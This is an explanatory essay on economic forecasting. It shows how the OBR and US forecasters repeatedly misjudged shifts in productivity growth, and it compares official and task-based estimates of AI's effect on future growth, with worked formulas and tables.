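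As late as 2015 the OBR assumed that productivity would be growing by about 2.2% a year towards the end of its five-year forecast. It lowered the assumption in March 2016 and again that November. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, noted that output per hour was still at about its pre-crisis level by October 2017, when the OBR announced that a larger cut was coming.

In November 2017, the OBR cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth by half a percentage point. This was the main reason it lowered its forecast of total GDP growth over five years from 7.5% to 5.7% (The Independent, 2017). It still expected productivity growth to pick up a little. The pandemic arrived before the five years were over, so nobody can cleanly judge the accuracy of that forecast.

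The OBR did not significantly change this judgement for the next eight years. *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025) describes its assumption as roughly halfway between productivity growth of 2.2% before the crisis and 0.5% after it. In late 2022 the assumption was 1.3%, more than double the recent average, according to City AM's *Optimism abounds in OBR forecasts, but just how feasible are they?* Each new forecast therefore predicted that growth would speed up. In March 2025 the OBR still expected growth to reach about 1¼% by 2029, although it put trend growth in 2024 at 0.3%. It also added a small boost from planning reforms.

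In November 2025 the OBR lowered its productivity growth assumption from 1.3% to 1.0%. By its own count, it had cut cumulative five-year productivity growth by a similar amount or more in five earlier forecasts. The new forecast still has trend growth recovering, from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). The OBR expects the effects of the pandemic and the energy crisis to fade, and AI to add 0.2 percentage points to growth by the fifth year. The 1.0% assumption is well above the 0.6% growth of the 2010s but far below the rate before 2008.

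### What the downgrades did to the public finances

The November 2025 downgrade alone would have lowered tax revenue in 2029-30 by about £16 billion. Yet the OBR raised its revenue forecast for that year by £16 billion, before counting any new policies, so other changes must have added about £32 billion. The OBR expected higher inflation and faster wage growth, and rising wages would push more income into higher tax bands because the government had frozen the thresholds. It also raised its spending forecast by £22 billion, so forecast borrowing went up by £6 billion.

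The OBR also calculated what would happen to the current budget, which is revenue minus day-to-day spending, if its new assumption proved wrong.

| Productivity growth (% a year) | Current budget in 2029-30 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | £6 billion deficit |
| 1.0 by the end of the forecast (central) | £22 billion surplus |
| 1.5 by the end of the forecast | £59 billion surplus |

If the revenue loss scales in proportion from the £16 billion, a downgrade as large as the one in 2017 would cost about £27 billion in 2029-30. This is only a rough estimate, and the 2017 downgrade itself probably cost less in cash terms because the economy was smaller.

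In an earlier fifty-year projection, the OBR assumed that productivity would grow by an average of 1.8% a year, which would multiply output per hour by 2.4 over the period. Growth of 1.0% a year would multiply it by only 1.6.

Overoptimistic forecasts can also change policy. Chadha (2023), in *The Missing Link*, argues that when debt failed to fall as planned, successive finance ministers raised taxes or cut spending to get back on target. According to NIESR, the research institute that published the note, much of the restraint fell on public investment, which would have done most to raise productivity. If so, the forecast errors made the slowdown slightly worse. But governments could have met their targets in other ways, so the forecasts are at most part of the cause.

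### The OBR's record compared with other forecasters

*The OBR's forecast performance* (Atkins, 2023) evaluated the 27 forecasts the OBR made over thirteen years. The OBR tended to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing. Its growth forecasts showed little bias over a two-year horizon but were too optimistic in the medium term. The Bank of England's growth forecasts were about as accurate as the OBR's.

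Whether the OBR has forecast more accurately than the Treasury, which made the official forecasts before 2010, depends on how one treats the pandemic. Atkins found that the pandemic made the OBR's mean errors larger than the Treasury's at every horizon. In a 2024 parliamentary answer (reproduced by Parallel Parliament), the government cited the same paper to say that the OBR's forecasts were "typically" more accurate. Both statements can be true, because one very large miss raises the mean error without changing the typical error much.

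The next table shows the OBR's errors in forecasting GDP growth, in percentage points, with positive numbers for overestimates. The average errors since 2010 come from its July 2025 evaluation, as quoted by the news service MNI, and the errors for 2024 come from the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026).

| Years ahead | OBR, average | Outside forecasters, average | OBR, for 2024 | Outside forecasters, for 2024 |
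|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 2 | +0.3 | – | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The OBR and outside forecasters were both too pessimistic one year ahead and too optimistic five years ahead. This similarity makes it hard to blame the OBR's optimism on its own model or on political pressure, though outside forecasters may partly copy official forecasts. The figures for 2024 are single observations, and the OBR's five-year-ahead figure comes from a scenario it published in July 2020, because its last forecast before the pandemic was already useless by then.

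Errors in borrowing forecasts have often had little to do with productivity. The government borrowed £152 billion in 2024-25. The OBR had forecast £85 billion two years earlier and £87 billion one year earlier, and outside forecasters were about as far off. Over those two years the economy grew by 0.8 percentage points less than the OBR had forecast. But prices rose so much faster than expected that GDP in money terms grew by 4.7 points more than forecast, and revenue was £35 billion higher. Borrowing still exceeded the forecast because spending was £101 billion higher, mainly due to inflation, higher interest rates and new spending decisions. Unlike CBO's audits, these comparisons do not remove the effects of policy changes made after the forecasts.

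### How a model can keep making the same error

Castle and colleagues explain the repeated overestimates with a very simple model, in which growth returns to a fixed mean at a steady pace:

forecast growth *h* years ahead = *m* + *r*<sup>*h*</sup> × (latest growth − *m*)

Here *m* is the mean, estimated from past data, and *r* is the share of the gap that remains after each year. Suppose growth has averaged 2% for decades, so *m* is 2. Suppose also that half of any gap closes each year, so *r* is 0.5. If growth then falls to 0.5% and stays there, the forecaster in this example still uses the old mean.

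| Years ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth (%) | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 1.95 |
| Actual growth (%) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Error (points) | +0.75 | +1.13 | +1.31 | +1.41 | +1.45 |

After five years the forecast level of output per hour is about 6% too high. A year after the first forecast, the forecaster starts from 0.5% growth again, and the formula gives the same five growth rates, each shifted one year later. Five annual forecasts therefore produce 25 errors, all overestimates, from a single event.

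The error *h* years ahead is (1 − *r*<sup>*h*</sup>) × (old mean − new mean), so it approaches 1.5 points, the full change in the mean. If growth returned to the mean more slowly, the errors would grow more slowly but would still all be positive. Before the shift, the same pull towards the mean had made the forecasts more accurate, because bad years were temporary.

Re-estimating average growth as new data arrive corrects forecasts only slowly. After five years of growth at 0.5%, a 20-year average is still 1.63%, so a five-year-ahead forecast based on it will be about 1.1 percentage points too high if growth stays at 0.5%. The 20-year trends that the Social Security actuaries used for death rates adjusted slowly for the same reason, and CBO was similarly late to recognize that Medicare spending growth had slowed.

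In *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez attribute much of the error to the OBR's large economic model, which the Treasury first built in the 1970s. A shift in the economy can change many of the relationships in the model's equations at once, and economists may need years of data to work out which ones. But the OBR sets its forecast for medium-term productivity growth largely by judgement, after a separate review of the economy's capacity. Before November 2025, it had judged that total factor productivity growth would return to halfway between its averages before and after the financial crisis. A better model would not have changed that judgement unless the OBR had also decided to give the model more weight.

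The halfway assumption was a hedge that limited the largest possible error. In the example, it gives a forecast of 1.25%, which is 0.75 points too high if the shift lasts and 0.75 points too low if growth recovers fully. This hedge makes sense when both outcomes are about equally likely, but it makes less sense after fifteen years of low growth.

The OBR seems to have put too much weight on growth returning to Britain's own past average. This is consistent with Pritchett and Summers' criticism that forecasters pull growth towards the mean too little, because Pritchett and Summers meant the average of all countries. Productivity had slowed across rich countries, so a forecaster who looked at growth elsewhere after 2008 would have had a reason to expect slower growth in Britain.

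### Correcting forecasts by their recent errors

Hendry showed in 2006 how to adapt standard models so that their forecasts adjust quickly after a shift. In a simple version of this idea, the forecaster corrects the equation by its latest error. With *m* at 2 and *r* at 0.5, the equation in the example is:

next year's growth = 1 + 0.5 × this year's growth

The equation gives 1.25% when growth is 0.5%, so the latest error is 0.75 points. Subtracting 0.75 from the equation lowers its constant from 1 to 0.25. Starting from growth of 0.5%, the corrected equation gives 0.5% for every future year, and the errors disappear. The forecaster can make this correction without knowing why the mean changed.

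With this method, one unusual year would alter the whole forecast, so Castle and colleagues use a smoothed version that averages over the previous two years. They applied it to the productivity data available at the time of each OBR forecast. For forecasts made before the pandemic, its root mean square errors were substantially smaller than the OBR's at horizons of about five quarters or more. When they extended the test to 2025, the two were about equally accurate up to roughly ten quarters ahead, and beyond that the smoothed method had a growing advantage.

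This is good evidence that the OBR could have made better five-year forecasts in this period by assuming that recent growth would continue, but much weaker evidence that this method is better in general. British productivity growth stayed low throughout, so the method was bound to do well. The dozens of forecasts also overlap, so they amount to very few independent tests, as with CBO's sixteen overestimates of spending.

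Revising forecasts quickly after a fall in growth makes them less accurate if the fall proves temporary. The next table compares forecasts of growth five years ahead from the old-mean model and a simplified version of the smoothed method, which predicts that growth will equal its average over the past two years. Growth falls from 2% to 0.5% in year 1, then either stays there or returns to 2% in year 3. The figures are forecast errors in percentage points.

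| Forecast made at the end of | Lasting fall: old mean | Lasting fall: two-year average | Temporary fall: old mean | Temporary fall: two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +1.45 | +0.75 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Year 2 | +1.45 | 0 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Year 3 | +1.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Year 4 | +1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 5 | +1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the fall lasts, the absolute errors of the old-mean model total about 7.3 points, and those of the two-year average total 0.75. If the fall is temporary, the totals are 0.1 and 3.0, respectively. The two-year average therefore has the smaller expected total error if the chance of a lasting fall is above about 31%. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but correcting for a lasting fall can reduce the expected error even when such a fall is unlikely. The calculation treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which they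 may not be for a government deciding how much to borrow.

During the pandemic, some of the OBR's forecasts erred in the opposite direction and were too pessimistic. Its central scenario of July 2020 assumed lasting economic damage. In 2026 the OBR concluded that this may have been too pessimistic, although later shocks make it hard to tell. The economy also rebounded faster than the OBR expected in 2021-22, and the OBR overestimated that year's borrowing by £108.6 billion (*Forecast evaluation report*, 2023). Sharp swings like these may be one reason the smoothed method lost its advantage at horizons between five and ten quarters once Castle and colleagues included the pandemic years.

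Forecasters also can't predict a shift in productivity growth by quickly correcting their forecasts. Doing so would have captured the US acceleration of the 1990s within a couple of years, but only after it had begun.

### Whether the OBR should have known

In 2010 the OBR had good reasons to forecast a recovery. Productivity had rebounded quickly after earlier shocks, and most other forecasters expected it to do so again. Chadha accepts that the error was widely shared, but calls the expected return to the mean a "statistical quirk" and says forecasters should have studied what was driving productivity. That is easier to say in hindsight, since economists have identified weak trade and the decline of finance as causes partly because productivity growth stayed low long enough for them to look for explanations.

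Forecasters also had reason to wait before lowering their forecasts, because early signs of weakness might be revised away. According to the OBR's *Productivity* pages, the OECD found that statisticians had tended to raise their first estimates of UK growth over time. Britain's statistics office was still revising its estimates of the early 1990s recession two decades later, and it repeatedly changed its estimates of growth after 2010. But the revisions have been too small to make the forecasts accurate. In 2025 the office raised its estimate of total real GDP growth from 2019 to 2024 by 0.5 percentage points, or about 0.1 points a year, whereas average annual productivity growth has been about 1.5 points lower since the crisis than before it.

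Data revisions have sometimes made the OBR's forecasts look worse. Earlier data suggested that productivity growth was rising after the pandemic towards the rate the OBR had assumed. But the official data available in November 2025 showed that output per hour had fallen by 0.5% a year over the previous two years. The labour survey behind those figures had a biased sample, and other measures showed some growth, but no faster than in the 2010s.

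By 2025 most other forecasters no longer agreed with the OBR. Thwaites and Christensen found that its productivity growth assumption was higher than most others, and even the reduced figure of 1.0% was at the top of their range. Keeping the halfway assumption for eight years is therefore harder to defend than making a similar judgement in 2010 or even 2017.

Some economists still thought the 2025 downgrade premature. *Navigating in the fog*, from the left-leaning think tank IPPR, warned that it would lead to damaging tax rises or spending cuts based on unreliable data. Provisional official figures showed output per hour falling by 0.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, while analysts at the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, using tax records instead, estimated that it grew by 2.1%, according to City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*.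 Pantheon's analysts thought it unreasonable to assume that productivity would stagnate forever. The OBR's lower forecast still assumes growth, and it will prove too high if productivity keeps growing at its average rate since 2010.

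## The US computer boom: a productivity change missed twice

American forecasters missed a lasting rise in productivity growth in the mid-1990s, and about ten years later they missed its end. The first mistake was the opposite of the later British one, in which forecasters spent fifteen years expecting a recovery that did not come. Computers and the internet drove much of the American rise, so it is the closest tested precedent for a technology used throughout the economy changing a country's growth rate.

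The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) divides post-war US productivity growth into four periods. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 2.9% a year from 1947 to 1972 and by 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1996. It then grew by 2.9% a year for about ten years and by 1.6% a year for the next fifteen. The information technology revolution began in the 1970s, but more than twenty years of slow growth passed before the benefits of computers appeared.

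### Projections from 1995 to 2004

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the projections of long-run productivity growth that CBO, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers and surveyed private forecasters made each winter. They also collected the growth figures available each January, which statisticians later revised. All numbers in the table are percentages.

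| Early in | CBO | White House | Private average | Previous year's growth, data at the time | Previous year's growth, 2004 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
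| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

In 1995 and 1996 the forecasters expected output per hour to grow by between 1.2% and 1.6% a year. From 1996 to 2003 its growth averaged 2.9%. Over eight years, growing at 2.9% rather than 1.2% leaves output per hour 14% higher. The projections barely changed until 1999, then jumped in 2000, and CBO's peaked at 2.7% in 2001.

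Forecasts of total output were further off, because they also missed other parts of the boom. Early in 1996, CBO projected that GDP would grow by 2.0% a year through 2000, but it grew by 4.1%. The White House had projected 2.3% and private forecasters 2.1%. Some of the error arose because statisticians later began to count software purchases as investment and changed some price measures, which added about 0.4 percentage points a year to measured growth in the mid-1990s.

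The forecasters had little chance of spotting the change early, because the data did not yet show it. In January 1997, official data showed productivity growth of 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, well below the old trend. The 1996 figure is now 2.5%, a level it first reached in the data available in January 1999. All three forecasters raised their projections sharply just after another large revision in late 1999.

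Even when the data improved, economists disagreed about what they meant. Nordhaus (2002) reports that the economist Robert Gordon found no rebound outside the computer industry after correcting for the business cycle and changes in measurement. Yet Edge and colleagues show that Gordon's estimates of trend growth rose from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

### How quickly forecasters learned

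Edge and colleagues found that a one-line rule reproduces most of these revisions:

new estimate of the trend = old estimate + *k* × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

They set *k* at 0.115, so a forecaster treats about a ninth of each surprise as lasting. If the old estimate is 1.3% and growth turns out to be 2.9%, the new estimate is about 1.5%. After five years of 2.9% growth it is 2.0%, and after ten it is 2.4%. Adjusting this slowly is best if the trend's typical yearly change is about an eighth the size of the temporary fluctuations around it. A sudden jump of 1.6 points in the trend is far larger than such a forecaster expects.

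Applied to the data available each January, the rule gives a trend of 1.3% in 1995, 1.0% in 1997, 1.4% in 1999 and 2.2% in 2001. These estimates dip and recover in the same years as the private forecasts. With the 2004 data, the trend rises gradually from 1.7% in 1995 to 2.0% in 2001. Bad data therefore explain why forecasters changed their minds so late and then so abruptly.

A forecaster who learned faster would have overestimated later productivity growth. With *k* at about 0.22, the estimate falls to 0.8% in 1997 and rises to 3.2% in 2004, just as the boom was ending.

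Forecasters were also slow to adjust after 1973, when productivity growth fell by about half. White House economists lowered their estimate of the trend from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, so they took about six years to recognise the full slowdown. Early in 1978, both CBO and the White House projected GDP growth of 4.8% a year through 1982, but actual growth was 1.8%. Productivity explains only part of that error, because two recessions fell within the period and CBO then described its medium-term projections as a goal for the economy. CBO's 2004 review of its forecasts described the late 1990s as a mirror image of the late 1970s, with forecasters in both periods expecting the previous trend to continue.

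### The slowdown after 2004

In February 2004, private forecasters projected long-run productivity growth of 2.6%, the highest figure in ten years of surveys. That September, CBO noted that productivity growth had held up very well through the 2001 recession, which suggested that the gains of the late 1990s were not just a temporary part of the boom. It warned that the trend remained very uncertain. Later research dates the start of the productivity slowdown to about 2004.

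Productivity grew only 1.65% a year from 2004 to mid-2011, down from 3.2% over the previous eight years (Kahn and Rich 2011, *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*). The three projections made in early 2004 were therefore about 0.5 to 1 percentage point too high for those years. They were closer than the 1996 projections had been, partly because CBO and the White House had not raised theirs all the way to the boom's average.

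James Kahn and Robert Rich had built a statistical model to detect changes in trend productivity growth. It assumes that the economy is in one of two states, with trend growth of about 3% in one and 1.3% in the other, and estimates the probability of each. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), they showed that productivity data alone could not establish that a switch had occurred in the 1990s. They added workers' pay and consumer spending, each per hour worked, because standard growth theory implies that both follow the same long-run trend as productivity. If all three speed up together, a lasting change is more likely.

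Kahn and Rich calculated that their model would have detected the 1990s acceleration within two years, although a confident conclusion required data up to the end of 1999. This test used the data available at each date. But they designed the model after the boom had begun, when they already knew there was an acceleration to detect, so the slowdown after 2004 was a harder test.

From mid-2005 the model gave some warning of a return to low growth, but the warning disappeared after statisticians revised pay growth upwards. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, called the warning a "false alarm" and put the probability of the low-growth state below 5%, although about two years of slow growth had already passed. After another data revision in mid-2007, the model suddenly indicated that a slowdown had begun in 2004. The model's signal became less clear again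 when productivity surged in 2009, and in June 2011 the probability of low growth was only about 40%. Revised data raised it to about 90% two months later.

The Cleveland Fed credits the model with detecting both changes within about two years. For the slowdown, that figure counts only the time to the first correct signal, which later became less certain. A policymaker who wanted a stable answer would have had to wait until 2011.

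| Change in trend | Growth before and after (% a year) | When forecasters or the model caught up | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from 1973 | 2.9 to 1.5 | White House estimate reached 1.5% in 1979 | 6 |
| Boom from 1996 or 1997 | 1.5 to 2.9 | All three projections reached at least 2.0% in 2000 | 3 to 4 |
| Slowdown from 2004 or 2005 | 3.2 to 1.65 | Kahn and Rich's model signalled it in 2007 and again, more firmly, in 2011 | 2 to 3, then 6 to 7 |

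Even with hindsight, researchers disagree about when the second slowdown began. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) dates it to 2004, the Cleveland Fed dates it to 2005, and two studies reviewed in *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) date it to around 2006.

### What became of the 2001 surplus

In January 2001, when its productivity projection peaked, CBO projected a federal surplus of $889 billion for 2011. The government instead ran a deficit of about $1.3 trillion. Most of the $2.2 trillion gap came from new laws rather than from forecasters extrapolating the productivity boom too far.

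CBO (2011) divided the gap by cause in May 2011, when it still expected that year's deficit to be $1.4 trillion, but it combined economic and technical changes in a single figure. For 2010, the economic part comes from a Congressional Research Service analysis reported in Tax Notes' *CRS Reviews Policy Changes to Reduce the Deficit* (2011), and the technical part is the remainder. The split for 2011 is a rough estimate that assumes the same proportions as in 2010.

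| Billions of dollars | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus projected in January 2001 | +796 | +889 |
| New laws | −1,516 | −1,652 |
| Economic changes | −135 | about −150 |
| Technical changes | −439 | about −490 |
| Result (2011 as estimated in May 2011) | −1,294 | −1,399 |

New laws account for 72% of the 2011 gap. Tax cuts contributed $517 billion, higher discretionary spending (including on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq) $523 billion, other spending laws $259 billion, and interest on the extra borrowing $353 billion.

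The economic share looks small for a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis. One reason is that the weak economy also lowered interest rates, which reduced interest payments on the debt and offset some of the lost revenue. Another is that CBO counts any fall in tax receipts beyond what lower incomes explain as technical rather than economic.

A rough calculation puts productivity's share of the gap at about 6%. Productivity growth averaged about 3.7% from 2001 to 2003 and 1.65% afterwards, or about 2.2% a year for 2001 to 2011, half a percentage point below CBO's projection. Over ten years, that difference lowers output by about 5%. With revenue at 18% of GDP and GDP at about $15.5 trillion, that reduces 2011 revenue by about $140 billion. The true figure is probably smaller, because the productivity data cover only part of the economy.

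The timing of the errors also makes productivity a less likely explanation. Economic and technical changes worsened the budget by $321 billion in 2002 and $372 billion in 2003, when productivity was growing by more than 4% a year. They worsened it by only $11 billion in 2007, well after the productivity slowdown had begun, but by $710 billion in 2009. Recessions fit this pattern much better, although the small total for 2007 may include larger errors that offset each other.

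CBO calls its breakdown "only a very rough approximation" because, as in its audits, it keeps the original cost estimate for each law. For example, the 2008 bank rescue still counts as $189 billion, although CBO later cut its estimate to $19 billion. CBO (2012) updated the figures once the actual 2011 results were known. In the updated figures, economic and technical changes account for 27.5% of the total swing from surplus to deficit over 2002 to 2011, according to *Source of Deficit 2002-2011*, a chart from Senator Grassley's office. The share was 28% in the earlier version.

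The breakdown also treats legislation and forecasting errors as separate, but the forecasts may have influenced the legislation. When Congress passed the first large tax cut in 2001, CBO was projecting surpluses of $5.6 trillion over ten years. Congress might have cut taxes by less if CBO had projected smaller surpluses, in which case some of the cost attributed to legislation was an indirect result of an optimistic projection.

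### How long a change takes to detect

A simple calculation shows why forecasters needed years to recognise these changes. Suppose that productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points, and that its average then shifts permanently by *d* points. The average of *n* years of growth has a standard error, or typical chance error, of *s*/√*n*. By a common rule of thumb, the shift stands out from chance when it is twice that size:

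*d* = 2*s*/√*n*, so *n* = (2*s*/*d*)²

With *s* at 1.5, a shift of three points takes 1 year to stand out, one point takes 9 years and half a point takes 36 years, because halving the shift quadruples the time needed.

The value of *s* matters just as much, and it depends on the data used. In Edge and colleagues' annual figures for 1990 to 2003, growth varied by about 1.1 points around its average before and after the 1996 acceleration. Kahn and Rich found a standard deviation of 3.9 points for quarterly growth at annual rates since World War II, which implies about 2 points for yearly growth if the quarters are independent.

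| Lasting change in growth (points) | Years needed if *s* = 1.1 | Years needed if *s* = 1.5 | Years needed if *s* = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 36 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3.0 | under 1 | 1 | 2 |

Recent data don't justify a value lower than 1.5. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026 but by only 2.4% over the year to that quarter. Productivity growth swung so sharply during the pandemic that the Cleveland Fed estimated its model only on data up to 2019.

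For the 1990s boom, with a shift of 1.4 points and an *s* of 1.5, the calculation gives a wait of between four and five years. Starting from 1996, the wait would end in 2000 or 2001, close to when forecasters raised their projections. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes accurate data, which the forecasters did not have.

Several of the other simplifications make the formula underestimate the wait. By the date it gives, a real shift has only about a 50% chance of having passed the threshold, because random variation may have held down growth. Raising that chance to 80% roughly doubles the wait.

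The formula also assumes that forecasters know the old average exactly. If they estimate it from 23 years of data, as they could have done for 1973 to 1995, they need about 15 years, instead of 9, to detect a one-point shift. They can never detect a half-point shift, because their estimate of the old average is too uncertain.

Forecasters also don't know when a shift began, and searching for the date makes it easier to mistake random variation for a real shift. Edge and colleagues report a test for a single break at an unknown date in more than fifty years of productivity data. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about 10% of the time, so the test falls short of the usual 5% standard, even though the period includes both the 1973 slowdown and the 1990s boom. Recessions and recoveries also make shifts harder to detect because they can push growth away from its trend for several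 years in a row.

Other data can shorten the wait, as pay and consumer spending did in Kahn and Rich's model. Forecasters also don't have to be nearly certain before they change a projection. The rule with *k* at 0.115 starts adjusting after one year, but only by a little, which limits the damage from false alarms.

BLS reports productivity growth of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. By the same calculation, with *s* at 1.5, a gap of 0.8 points takes about 14 years to distinguish from chance, and fewer than seven have passed. The gap is now about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is suggestive but could easily be chance.

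More elaborate models don't settle the question either. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the economy had entered a high-growth period by the end of 2025 at 57% using labour productivity and 21% using total factor productivity. Labour productivity also gave the more optimistic signal when the model had only data up to 1997. The bank's economists see this resemblance as a reason for cautious optimism. It is weak evidence, however, because the Cleveland Fed found several occasions when its own model showed early signs of a change in trend that later data did not confirm.

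## Forecasts of AI's effect on growth and how they are built

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth range from about 0.1 percentage points to more than 25. Productivity data can't yet show which is right, so readers have to judge the assumptions behind each estimate. It also helps to check whether each forecast is for total growth, including AI's effect, or only for the growth that AI adds.

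### Official baselines

CBO's February 2026 outlook adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for AI from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that this makes output in 2036 1% higher than it would be without AI. Even with AI's contribution, CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average GDP growth of only 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

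CBO expects the generative AI applications "currently in production" to make businesses more efficient, but only gradually, because firms take years to build such technologies into their operations (quoted in Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*). CBO's allowance for AI therefore reflects the products on the market around the end of 2025 and gives little or no weight to better ones that may follow.

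CBO also sees uncertainty in both directions. AI could speed up the development of new products, or it could only sustain the pace of innovation of the last two decades. The 25-year average behind CBO's productivity projection already includes the gains from the internet and smartphones, so if AI only replaces them as the next source of improvement, it would not raise productivity growth above the projected trend.

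The allowance for AI is hard to see in CBO's headline figures because slower growth in the number of workers offsets it. CBO now expects the population to grow by 0.3% a year, half the rate it projected a year earlier, and its forecast for economic growth after 2026 has barely changed. The allowance is also small compared with the uncertainty in CBO's projections. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 2.4 percentage points wide, 24 times the size of the allowance.

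Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would include a boost larger than 0.1 points, though he doubted that anybody could know the right number.

The Administration projects growth of 3.0% a year. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) builds this from six components, which the next table compares with the past. All figures are in percentage points a year, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The last component is negative because national accounts assume no productivity growth in government and households.

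| Component | 1953–2019 | 2007–2019 | 2019 to mid-2025 | Projection to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of them in the labour force | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Share of the labour force in work | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Weekly hours | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Output per hour, businesses outside farming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
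| Difference between the whole economy and those businesses | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Total output | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The Administration's projection depends almost entirely on output per hour growing by 2.9% a year for eleven years. Output per hour grew at that pace during the computer boom, which lasted about ten years. The Administration points out that the United States has kept up such a pace for longer, from 1948 to 1963. It attributes the projected growth to deregulation, the 2025 tax law and AI, but gives no separate figure for any of them.

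Little of the 1.2-point gap between the two growth projections comes from the number of workers. In both, the share of adults in the labour force falls by about 0.1% a year. The Administration projects population growth 0.2 points higher than CBO does, but its figure covers only people aged 16 and over, so the true difference is probably smaller. At least 1.0 point of the gap must therefore come from output per worker.

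Nobody outside the Administration can say how much of that comes from AI. Without its AI allowance, CBO's projection would be about 1.7%, so if the two agreed on everything else, the Administration would be assuming that AI adds about 1.3 points a year. If the Administration expects most of the gain to come from deregulation and tax cuts, its AI boost could be as small as CBO's. After ten years, the economy would be about 12% larger under the Administration's projection than under CBO's.

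In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, forecast growth of 5% in 2027, compared with 3.1% in the official projection. The Administration's mid-year update was due on 15 July, a deadline administrations often miss, and had not appeared by 22 August, according to Chinn (2026), *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*.

Other official forecasts are closer to CBO's, including the OBR's 0.2 points for Britain by the fifth year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared nine forecasts of average US growth from 2025 to 2029. Eight, including the IMF's and CBO's, were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, an earlier White House forecast, was 2.8%.

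### Task-based estimates

Task-based estimates start from the tasks that workers do and ask how many of them AI could do more cheaply. The basic formula is:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI can affect × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of total costs

The last term is needed because AI saves labour on a task but not the cost of buildings and machines.

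The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 for what became the best-known low estimate. He counted 19.9% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years. From early experiments he took an average labour saving of 27%, and he put labour's share of costs at 57%:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

Total factor productivity is then 0.7% higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu considered this too high because the experiments tested tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn. He thought 0.05 points a year was more realistic, The Spokesman-Review reports.

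Estimates of total factor productivity understate the effect on output, because a more productive economy also attracts more investment. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, the standard growth equation gives:

extra output growth = extra growth of total factor productivity / (1 − *a*)

With capital's share *a* at a third, this multiplies the gain by 1.5, although the full effect may take longer than ten years. The 2024 estimate by Acemoglu, the leading sceptic, rises from 0.07 points to about 0.1 points when converted to output growth, which is about the same as CBO's allowance for AI.

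The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The next table changes them one at a time, keeping labour's share at 57%. Only the first row is a published estimate.

| Inputs | Tasks affected (%) | Worth automating (%) | Labour saving (%) | Gain over ten years (%) | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 19.9 | 23 | 27 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| All affected tasks worth automating | 19.9 | 100 | 27 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
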